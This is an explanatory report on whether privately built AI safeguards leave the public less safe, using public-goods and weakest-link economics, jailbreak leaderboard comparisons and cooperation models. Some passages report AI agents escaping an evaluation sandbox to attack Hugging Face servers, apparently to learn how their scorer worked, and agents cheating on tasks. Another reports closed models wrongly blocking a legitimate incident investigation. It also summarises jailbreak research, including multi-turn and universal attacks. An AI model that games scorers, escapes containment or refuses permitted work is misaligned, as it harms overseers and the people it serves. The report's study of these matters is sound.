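# Private AI safeguards, shared standards and collective safety

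## What makes an AI safeguard private, and what would it mean to share it?

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from causing or assisting serious harm. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and limiting who may use it. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, mostly build these measures themselves. Each tests them by its own methods and decides what to tell outsiders about the attacks that got through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Whether this leaves available AI systems as a whole less safe than they could be depends partly on engineering and partly on economics, because a company that pays for safety work does not receive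 all of the benefit.

### The layers around a chatbot

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to start a car without its key. The person may have lost the key or may want to steal the car. The developer could have removed material on car theft from the model's training data, but probably did not, because mechanics need much of the same knowledge. It will have used people's ratings of sample answers to train the model to refuse requests that look like theft. Separate programs, called classifiers, may scan both the question and the answer and block either. The developer can also monitor an account over time and close it. Other safeguards lie outside the company, such as the car's immobiliser and neighbours who might notice a theft.

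The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups safeguards into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist or absorb harm. It depicts the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and the hope is that the holes seldom line up.

A car thief could ask a chatbot how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and ask about the wiring in another, and each question would look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same example of a jailbreak, an input technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Only a monitor that covers both conversations could connect the two questions, and no monitor covers both if the thief asks the second question on a different company's chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers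 with just ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of 2025 about half the time.

Real products have much the same layers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry when it released the model in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to refuse or give safe partial answers, ran real-time classifiers, acted against individual accounts, and used identifiers to help trace abuse by the end users of other firms' products. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts current practice into five families: limiting what a model knows, shaping how it behaves, detecting misuse, controlling access, and giving outsiders information and tools for their own defence. Only the last extends beyond the developer's own product. The Forum also notes that developers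 choose different mixes depending on how they release a model, whom they expect to attack it and how much risk they will accept.

### Four things a company can share or keep

In this report, a safeguard is private when one developer designs, tests and runs it by its own methods and nobody else can inspect, reuse or connect to it. Few safeguards are private in every respect, because a safeguard has several parts that a company can release separately.

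One thing a company can keep private or share is its knowledge of attacks and failures, such as the wording of a jailbreak that worked or a record of something a filter missed. It can warn others about these without revealing how its filters work. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

Another part is the test, meaning the tasks, procedure and scoring that show how well a safeguard works. In mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed standardised methods for assessing what models can do as still under development by the Forum's members.

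The technical interface is the format in which systems exchange signals. A developer can put a hidden mark in the images its model generates, but the mark helps a newspaper or social network only if their detectors can read it. Engineers call systems from different companies interoperable when they can exchange signals and act on them.

The last part is the rule for deciding how much protection is enough. Companies have published a good deal about their rules, which differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares their safety frameworks. In the versions it compares, OpenAI's "High" risk tier requires security controls and safeguards, and the company released GPT-5 under that tier. Meta does not release a model that it rates "High". At Microsoft, "High" triggers further review and mitigation. NVIDIA uses scores from one to five, and xAI bases its thresholds on results from public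 benchmarks. The frameworks cover similar dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so they differ mostly in where they set thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one.

A company can share any one of these and keep the rest private. With a shared test, for example, an outside laboratory could write five hundred dangerous requests, send them to every company's chatbot through the ordinary customer interface, and count how many get a useful answer. One company might do well because it filtered its training data and another because it runs an expensive classifier, but the laboratory needs no code from either. Car crash tests work in a similar way, fixing the barrier and the speed but leaving the car's design to the manufacturer. Developers can also share an interface by writing the same mark into their images, even if they use entirely different models to make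 them.

Rules can also leave technique open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) observes that company frameworks name general safeguards, such as refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs, without detailing how developers apply them. The Future of Life Institute is more critical of Anthropic's standard for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It objects that the standard asks for threat modelling, layered defence, attack testing and quick repair as high-level outcomes, with no measurable protocol. The Institute is right about measurement, because without it nobody can tell whether two companies that both claim to meet the standard have done the same thing. But setting outcomes and leaving the method open is not a fault, since several companies with different technology could adopt such a rule together.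 The four are therefore separable but not wholly independent, because a common rule that includes a number needs a common test to produce it.

### Public goods, club goods and free riders

Whether anyone will pay for a shared test or a shared warning depends on two properties that economists use to classify goods. A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and *excludable* if someone can shut others out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry traces the first idea to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. Together they give four kinds of goods. Food is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. Fish stocks are a common resource, rivalrous but hard to keep people away from. A film in a cinema is a club good, because one more viewer takes nothing from the others but the cinema can turn away people without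 tickets. National defence is a public good, because nobody uses it up and nobody can shut a resident out of it.

Public goods encourage free riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing oneself. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a group are tempted to free ride when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each would lose more by contributing than they would gain from their own contribution, and one member's choice hardly affects what the others do.

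The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a two-person case that transfers easily to two AI companies. Let a shared test cost 150 to build and be worth 100 to each company. Together they value it at 200, so somebody should build it. If they split the cost, each ends up with 100 − 75 = 25. If one pays for everything, it ends up with 100 − 150 = −50 and the other enjoys the full 100 for nothing. If neither pays, both get 0. Now look at it from one company's side. If the other company pays, not paying brings 100 instead of 25. If the other does not pay, not paying brings 0 instead of −50. Not paying is better either way, and so the test never appears. (Strictly, that outcome contains a free rider problem but no free riding, since there is nothing to ride on.)

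The result changes if the builders can lock out a company that has not paid, which makes the test a club good. A company whose rival is willing to pay its half now gets 25 if it joins and 0 if it stays out, so it joins. Both paying becomes a stable outcome, although neither paying remains one too. Excludability can therefore help safety, because being able to keep competitors from using a good defence can be the reason that anyone paid for it. But it also denies the outsider something that could have been provided at no extra cost, and with safeguards, the outsider's users and the people they might harm lose that protection too.

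AI safety contains goods of several kinds at once:

| Part of AI safety | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published defence | No | No, once it is public | Public |
| A confidential attack database | No | Yes | Club |
| A safety certificate | No | Yes, the issuer can refuse it | Club |
| A safety team's working hours | Yes | Yes | Private |
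| The public's protection from a catastrophe | No | No | Public |

Some of these entries would change under different conditions. A patent would let its owner restrict use of the published defence. An attack database that one company keeps to itself is a club with one member, and the company could admit others at little cost. A certificate loses its value to every holder if the issuer gives it to anyone who asks. The rows also depend on each other, because a company that wants to use a published defence must still spend its engineers' time fitting it to its own model.

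### AI safety as a global public good

Researchers have described safe AI as a public good since at least 2016. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) applied the idea to a future in which governments build superintelligent systems. It borrowed a distinction between goods whose supply depends on everyone's total effort and those whose supply depends on the weakest effort. The fullest recent treatment is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners. It has sixteen authors from institutions in China, Europe, the United States and elsewhere, and includes a warning that not all of them agree with every point.

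Their economic argument is the free rider argument applied globally. A safety measure protects people far beyond the company or country that paid for it, but the payer bears the cost, so markets are likely to supply too few such measures. They count the protection itself as a public good, and often the knowledge that safety research produces. Computing power, research money and specialists are not public goods, because they are rivalrous and excludable. The tools for providing the protection, from technical standards to governance frameworks, may also be rivalrous or excludable.

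The label "private" fits the protection a safeguard provides, but it fits the knowledge behind the safeguard rather badly. Blomquist and colleagues argue that advances in areas such as robustness to attack may be protected as intellectual property for a time but end up influencing practice across the field, and they point to its tradition of open papers and open-source code. Companies can drop that tradition, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that excludability changes with law and technology. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to radio broadcasts, for example, but digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners. A developer can keep a classifier's training data secret for as long as it likes, and outsiders often cannot even tell which published methods a company has adopted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that nobody outside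 the companies developing the most advanced models knows how far they use the research on helping human raters judge complex answers.

Some people also defend secrecy on safety grounds. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox": work that makes models more reliable or easier to understand may also make them more powerful, so a state or company that shares it may strengthen a rival. They consider monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and access controls easier to separate from capability than work such as technical alignment research, which aims to get a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A company could share much of the more separable work without giving away its model. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that a company that expects to hand over its safety advances may invest less in making them, and that a duty assigned to all of humanity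 may put too little responsibility on the few developers able to carry it out.

They leave open, for later research, whether there are cases where patents and trade secrets can restrict a measure's benefits, yet its failure would hurt people whom nobody can shield. This describes a private safeguard almost exactly. For example, a company can keep its filter against biological weapons advice secret from competitors, but if the filter failed, a resulting epidemic could spread beyond the company's own customers.

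### Less safe than what?

The claim that private safeguards weaken safety needs to specify an alternative. Private safeguards are better than none. A more useful comparison is with the same companies, models and roughly the same spending, but with some of the knowledge, tests, interfaces or rules shared. Sharing could make safety worse if the common rule is lax or if every company installs the same faulty filter. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described the choice of baseline as an open question even for a single model.

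The value of sharing a safeguard also depends on whose safety is at stake. When a careful company keeps its methods private, its own customers may lose nothing, but those methods might have greatly helped customers of a less careful company. Some of the people at risk never chose any product, such as victims of sexual images that someone else made with an AI tool. The type of harm can matter too. Bad cooking advice from a chatbot mostly affects its users and its maker, who have good reason to fix it, but someone seeking help with a weapon can try one model after another until one answers.

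Developers could share some of what they know, test, connect or require, with the models and budgets they have. The question is whether this would lower the risk of serious misuse or catastrophe for people who may never have used an AI product, and which part developers should share.

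## Does the weakest model set the safety of the whole?

A developer that improves its safeguards makes its own chatbot harder to misuse, but whether the public becomes safer depends on the kind of harm and on what other developers do. A better safeguard on one chatbot may change nothing if people seeking help with a weapon switch to another. But a company that prevents an accident with its own software reduces harm whatever its competitors do.

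### Minimum, sum and maximum

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian builds on a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer to describe three simple ways individual efforts can combine to protect a group. He uses the example of a city under attack. If the wall's strength depends on all the work that went into it, everyone's work helps. If the wall varies in height, the enemy comes over the lowest part. If the city has several complete walls, only the highest one matters.

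Varian writes the probability that the defence holds as P(F). P rises with F, and F combines the efforts x₁, x₂ and so on of everyone involved. The three cases differ only in how F combines them:

| Case | F | F when three companies' efforts are 2, 5 and 9 | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | Someone seeking help with a weapon tries several chatbots |
| Total effort | x₁ + … + xₙ | 16 | Each company's AI agents cause accidents |
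| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 9 | One company invents a defence that the others can copy |

Suppose someone can pay for three more units of effort. Adding them to the company at 9 raises the total to 19 and the maximum to 12, but leaves the minimum at 2. Adding them to the company at 2 also raises the total to 19, but raises the minimum to 5 and leaves the maximum at 9. The same money can therefore do a lot of good or none, depending on which formula describes the harm.

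The number of companies can matter too. Varian finds that when participants face different costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs. Suppose each developer independently has a one in ten chance of releasing a poorly protected model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, with four developers and about 79% with fifteen. But when all the participants in Varian's model are identical, their number makes no difference to the weakest-link result.

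### Accidents add up

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

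Hugging Face had not built these agents and had no say in how OpenAI contained them. Stronger safeguards at Anthropic or Google would not have protected Hugging Face. Only OpenAI could have prevented this accident, but doing so would have helped Hugging Face even if every other developer had stayed careless.

Varian's formula fits rather loosely, since in his version everyone works on the same wall. Here each company has its own risk, the damage adds up across companies, and a company that runs more agents counts for more. Some recent measurements give an idea of how such a sum behaves. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's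 Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If each of those models ran 1,000 tasks and cheated at those rates, they would cheat 8 + 41 + 509 + 628 = 1,186 times in total. Halving Grok's rate would prevent about 255 of those cases, even though Gemini's rate is higher. If safety depended only on the worst model, that improvement would achieve nothing. Halving Astra's rate would prevent only 4 cases, so improving the worst performers still brings the largest gains. Most cheating on a test harms nobody, and the tracker's scenarios are not a sample of real work. But each developer can lower the total without waiting for the others.

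### One invention is enough, if others adopt it

Finding a new defence is closest to the best-shot case, in which one success is enough for everyone. Once a company publishes a method for building a good filter, a second company that discovers the same method adds little. If the first company keeps its method secret, however, only its own customers benefit.

A published defence protects only the models whose developers install it, so attackers can still choose a poorly defended model even when the industry's best safeguards are excellent. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found such a gap between developers' safeguards. They trace the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with a model in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. In their view, the developers with weaker safeguards could have prevented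 the failures found in the tests by using methods that other companies had already described publicly and put into products.

### What it cost to break four models

Timm and colleagues carried out the comparison for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, in July 2026. They tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A computer assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from a library of components, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

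A jailbreak may produce one bad answer by luck, and a serious attacker needs many, so the researchers looked for *universal* jailbreaks. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area (54 of 72). To keep the testing manageable, the researchers tried a jailbreak on all 72 requests only if it had worked on half of a set of 8 and then on half of another 24.

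The researchers used automated graders to classify whether each answer gave real help, and checked them against human judgements on 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The test therefore probably undercounted jailbreaks, but the difference between the models is far too large for grading errors to explain.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's attacks, 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (46%) worked on Gemini. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

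The researchers used the random search to estimate that an attacker with their tools would have to spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for the two strongest models, so the researchers could only give a lower limit of about $14,200. Universal jailbreaks may still exist for those models, because even if one random attack in 1,000 worked, a run of 1,000 attacks would find none about 37% of the time. The true cost for them could be a little above $14,200 or far higher.

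FAR.AI advertised the test conditions as identical, which is nearly right. All four models faced the same attacks and requests, but their settings for reasoning and answer length differed somewhat. Longer answers could in principle contain more harmful detail, but the researchers saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

More importantly, the $58 attack seems not to have worked in biology. FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every area tested, but under the technical report's criteria a jailbreak needs to work in only one area to count. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on xAI's earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an introduction to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave,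 also describes biology as the one area where the method did not break Grok and Gemini. So $58 is not the cost of getting help with a biological weapon, which is among the harms that developers have worked hardest to prevent.

### Where an improvement would count

For the other areas, suppose an attacker needs one universal jailbreak, does not care which model it works on, and can find the cheapest. FAR.AI's overall estimates then give these results:

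| Change | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | $58 |
| The two strongest become ten times harder to break | $58 | $278 | over $142,000 | $58 |
| Only Grok catches up with the strongest | over $14,200 | $278 | over $14,200 | $278 |
| Grok and Gemini both catch up | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

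If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to break, this attacker would still pay $58. If xAI alone caught up, its model would become at least 245 times harder to break, but the attacker's cost would rise less than fivefold. Most of the collective gain would come only if Google improved as well.

Even that gain depends on who the attackers are. Varian adds an adversary to his model and finds that the adversary gives up if its cost of effort, relative to what it stands to win, is higher than the defender's. A curious person might stop at $278, but a group planning a mass-casualty attack would hardly abandon it over an extra $220, and might well pay $14,200. A higher minimum helps when it exceeds what some attackers can or will spend, so the rise from $278 to over $14,200 probably matters much more than the rise from $58 to $278.

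The dollar figures also measure search effort, not a market price. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build. An attacker without it would have to spend more, though one who was given a working jailbreak would spend nothing. Timm and colleagues use the figures mainly to compare models. They graded the harmful answers for detail and relevance but did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped someone do real damage. The answers may well have been useful, since they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably less competent.

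### The weakest model depends on the test

Which model is weakest depends on the test, though the argument so far assumes that there is a single weakest model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. (A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls or authorises.) The technology company Cisco attacked each model with single messages and in longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the attacks' success rates ranged from about 8% to 88%.

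The models ranked differently in the two tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest failure rate in the longer conversations. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. A setting could matter as much as the choice of company. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attackers' success rate in long conversations by more than 40 percentage points. A regulator who relied only on the single-message results could easily misjudge which model most needed repair.

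Which model is weakest can also depend on the harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies roughly measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long his team needs to break them. One provider's latest model might take about 30 minutes and another's about five hours. He reports an even wider gap within a single model, which took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had focused on the harms it thought most dangerous. FAR.AI's results for biology fit this pattern, and both sets of results suggest identifying the weakest model separately for each harm.

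Davies gives two further reasons not to read FAR.AI's ranking as permanent. First, his team at AISI had broken every model it had tried, including ones with strong safeguards. FAR.AI's test left out whole categories of more powerful attack, so the absence of a universal jailbreak there is compatible with AISI's result. Second, his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. He attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment and only slightly to greater general capability, so a weak developer can catch up if it chooses to spend the money.

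Newer figures show smaller differences between some of the leading closed models. Gray Swan has tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. For chemical weapons, the chance of a break in one attempt was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. This fourfold gap is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's hundredfold one, because Gray Swan measures the chance of success and FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a reusable attack. The two results therefore do not show whether Google has closed the gap since July. The chance of a break also rises with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 13% against Astra and 44% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica also reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

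### When a weak model may not matter

A chatbot that answers every dangerous question is of little use to an attacker if its answers are wrong, so the minimum covers only models that can do the task. If model i has capability kᵢ and a task needs capability q, the weakest link for that task is the smallest xᵢ among models with kᵢ ≥ q. An old model without safeguards therefore counts only for easy tasks.

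OpenAI tested something close to this in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained its model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The resulting model still did worse on tests of dangerous capability than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level for biological risk. On that evidence, a person who stripped the safeguards from gpt-oss would not have gained the most dangerous abilities then available. OpenAI had an interest in this result, which supported the release of its own model, and the test concerned the capabilities of 2025.

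Ignoring weak models can also make a safety estimate too optimistic. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can combine models that are each safe when tested alone to complete harmful tasks that none of the models completes by itself. For such tasks, even the lowest individual safety score overstates how safe the whole set is.

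To switch models, an attacker also needs a new account, perhaps a new means of payment, and time to learn how another system behaves. Each failed attempt gives a company a chance to notice them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up, or attract enough attention to be caught. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of detecting and reporting an attacker before they move on. Someone who tries three well-defended models before reaching a weak one would get there undetected with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. Strong safeguards at the first three companies would therefore stop about half of such attackers, an effect the simple minimum leaves out.

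The calculation changes if the attacker already knows which model is weakest and can start there. FAR.AI withheld the details of the attacks that worked but named the models, so its public ranking gives this information to attackers as well as customers. Perhaps this does little harm when a search on the weakest model costs only $58, since a determined person could find the weakness anyway. It would matter more if weaknesses were expensive to find.

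### Models that anyone can download

A developer can detect misuse only if it can see how its model is used. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and run the model on their own hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts these models with Anthropic's closed ones. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has far less chance of seeing such use, and has no account to close when the model runs on someone else's computer. Users can also alter the model to undo its refusal training. Davies says that defenders have made much less progress against attackers who can change the weights directly.

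Once an open-weight model can perform a dangerous task, the minimum protection against that task falls close to zero, and no improvement to a closed model can raise it. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Closed safeguards then protect mainly against tasks that open-weight models cannot yet do. They delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best OpenAI and Anthropic models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the company's own claim about a harmless skill, but software skill is also useful in cyberattacks, so OpenAI's reassuring result from 2025 may already be a poor guide to cyber misuse.

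Some safeguards would still work after a user downloads the model. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Gleave is very optimistic about filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since a user cannot unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. A developer would have to do this before release, and the user could still try to teach the model the missing material afterwards.

Restricting open-weight models also has a drawback. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff tried to reverse engineer the attack with advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight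 models to help with the investigation.

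## Why would a developer spend less on safety than everyone would want?

Some developers still offer models that are easy to break, although competitors have publicly described better defences. Carelessness or ordinary self-interest could explain this. A developer pays the whole cost of a safeguard but receives only part of the benefit, so a company that fully understands the risk may still choose weak protection.

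### Spending 10 to prevent 30

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents an expected loss of $30 million. Without the safeguard, the developer would bear $5 million of that loss, through lawsuits or lost customers, and everyone else would bear $25 million. If the developer installs the safeguard, it spends $10 million to save $5 million and ends up $5 million worse off. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains $20 million, which is the $30 million loss prevented minus the $10 million cost.

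More generally, suppose a safeguard costs c and prevents a loss B, of which the developer would have borne a share s. The safeguard is worth having if B > c, but the developer profits from it only if sB > c. In the example, s is one sixth and would have to exceed one third for the developer to profit. A court or an angry customer could make the developer bear more of the loss. The developer would also install the safeguard out of self-interest if another company published a tested method that cut the cost from 10 to 4.

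A developer that gets only a small share of the benefit from safety spending will usually still spend something, so it can have a real safety team and do far too little. Suppose that spending x prevents a loss of 12√x, so that each extra unit of money helps less than the one before. Society does best when the developer spends 36, but a developer that would bear only a sixth of the loss does best by spending 1. The ratio would differ for other curves.

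Whether developers would sign a binding safety agreement also depends on who bears the harm from accidents. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and prevents an accident that would cost that developer 5 and others 25. The 25 might fall on five other developers, at 5 each, perhaps because customers turn against the whole industry. If all six pay for the safeguard, each spends 10 and avoids 30, a gain of 20. But each would still be 5 better off by not paying, whatever the others do, so the six have a strong reason to sign a binding agreement. If the 25 falls on the public instead, an agreement would leave every developer 5 worse off, and a purely profit-seeking company would refuse to sign.

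*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise counts low safety spending as a collective action problem for companies only if the companies themselves would prefer a safer outcome. Industry agreements can therefore deal with losses that developers impose on each other, but they give profit-seeking companies little reason to prevent losses that fall on outsiders.

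### When everyone depends on the lowest level

The incentives change if safety depends on the least careful developer, as it roughly does when someone tries several chatbots for help with a weapon. Let each developer choose a safety level, at a cost of one unit per level, and let each receive twice the lowest level that anyone has chosen. A developer's payoff is then 2 × (lowest level) − (own level):

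| One developer's level | Payoff if the others are all at 0 | Payoff if the others are all at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 |

Each developer does best by matching the others. If all of them choose level 3, the outcome is stable, meaning that no developer gains by changing its level alone. The same is true if all choose 0. A developer that drops to 2 while the others stay at 3 saves 1 but loses 2 in protection. All of them prefer the outcome at 3 to the one at 0, so the problem is one of mutual assurance. An announced standard can hold without punishment if each developer expects the others to follow it.

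A developer that chooses safety level 3 gets a payoff of 3 if everyone else does too, and −3 if anyone chooses level 0. Choosing level 0 always gives a payoff of 0. Level 3 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others comply is above one half. Reaching the same standard takes more trust in a larger industry. If developers comply independently, each must be at least 79% reliable when there are four of them, and at least 95% reliable when there are fifteen.

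The standard can also fail because one developer values safety too little. Suppose a fourth company values each step of collective safety at 0.5 instead of 2. This is the developer from the first example, which got back 5 for every 10 it spent. At level 3 its payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 3 = −1.5, so it chooses 0 whatever the others do. The other three then gain nothing from their own spending, so they do best at 0 as well. They forgo a combined payoff of 9, which is more than the 1.5 the fourth would have lost at level 3.

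The three could pay the fourth slightly more than 1.5 to stay at level 3, or give it tools that make compliance cheaper. Each would still keep almost 2.5. They would have to agree on who pays, which is a smaller version of the free rider problem, but the sums are much less than what they stand to lose.

### Interdependent security

Few real dangers depend entirely on whoever is least careful. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a less extreme case in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using the example of airlines and bombs in luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bag transferred from a careless airline may still contain a bomb.

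In an example with unrealistically large risks, two airlines each decide whether to pay 90 to screen their own bags for bombs. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags. If its partner does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that the partner passes it a bomb, whether or not it screens its own bags. If the partner screens, the airline does better to screen, because screening costs 90 and not screening has an expected loss of 100. If the partner does not screen, the airline does better not to screen, because its expected total is 90 + 200 = 290 with screening and 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 without it (the 0.9 reflects that it can lose the 1,000 only once).

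Screening is worth less to an airline if its partner doesn't screen, because a bag from the partner may destroy the plane anyway. With these numbers, screening is worth 100 if the partner screens and 80 if it doesn't. Both airlines screen if it costs less than 80, and neither does if it costs more than 100. Between 80 and 100, it is stable for both to screen or for neither to, and persuading one airline to screen is enough to get the other to screen too.

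Similarly, an AI developer might contain its own agents perfectly and still lose its business because a competitor's agents caused a disaster and governments shut down the industry. This reasoning applies best to events that can happen only once. When the harm from separate accidents adds up, a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the value of a company's own precautions.

### Five conditions for cooperation

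Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, put these cases into one framework. A company can cooperate, by developing its systems responsibly, or defect. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

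Each of the five terms gives a condition that makes cooperation more likely:

| Condition | What it means in the formula | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Companies let others see what they are doing |
| Shared upside | a is high | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b is not too low | A company that is careful alone does not lose its market |
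| Low advantage | c is low | A company that cuts corners gains only a small lead |
| Shared downside | d is low | Both companies expect to suffer from an unsafe industry |

The formula helps to show when trust is enough for companies to cooperate. In the weakest-link game, a choice between levels 3 and 0 gives a = 3, b = −3, c = 0 and d = 0, so companies cooperate once p exceeds one half. For a test that two companies could build together, a = 25, b = −50, c = 100 and d = 0, and no value of p is high enough. If the builders can lock out a company that has not paid, p does not change, but c falls from 100 to 0, so companies cooperate once p exceeds two thirds.

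Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. They note that very rapid AI progress might leave few chances to respond. They also acknowledge that real companies choose how much to spend on safety rather than simply cooperating or defecting, and that others may be unable to tell whether a company kept an agreement.

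### Two firms that can watch each other

A developer can also give up speed for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up with what models can do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

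In one model, two competing firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, an extra unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and an extra unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

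Each firm can race at speed 1 or pace at speed g, just along the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. If the risk of disaster is below this value, racing is worth the risk and permanent pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because it falls behind. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, a firm would rather slow down even while its rival races, so a perpetual race is not stable. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the airline example.

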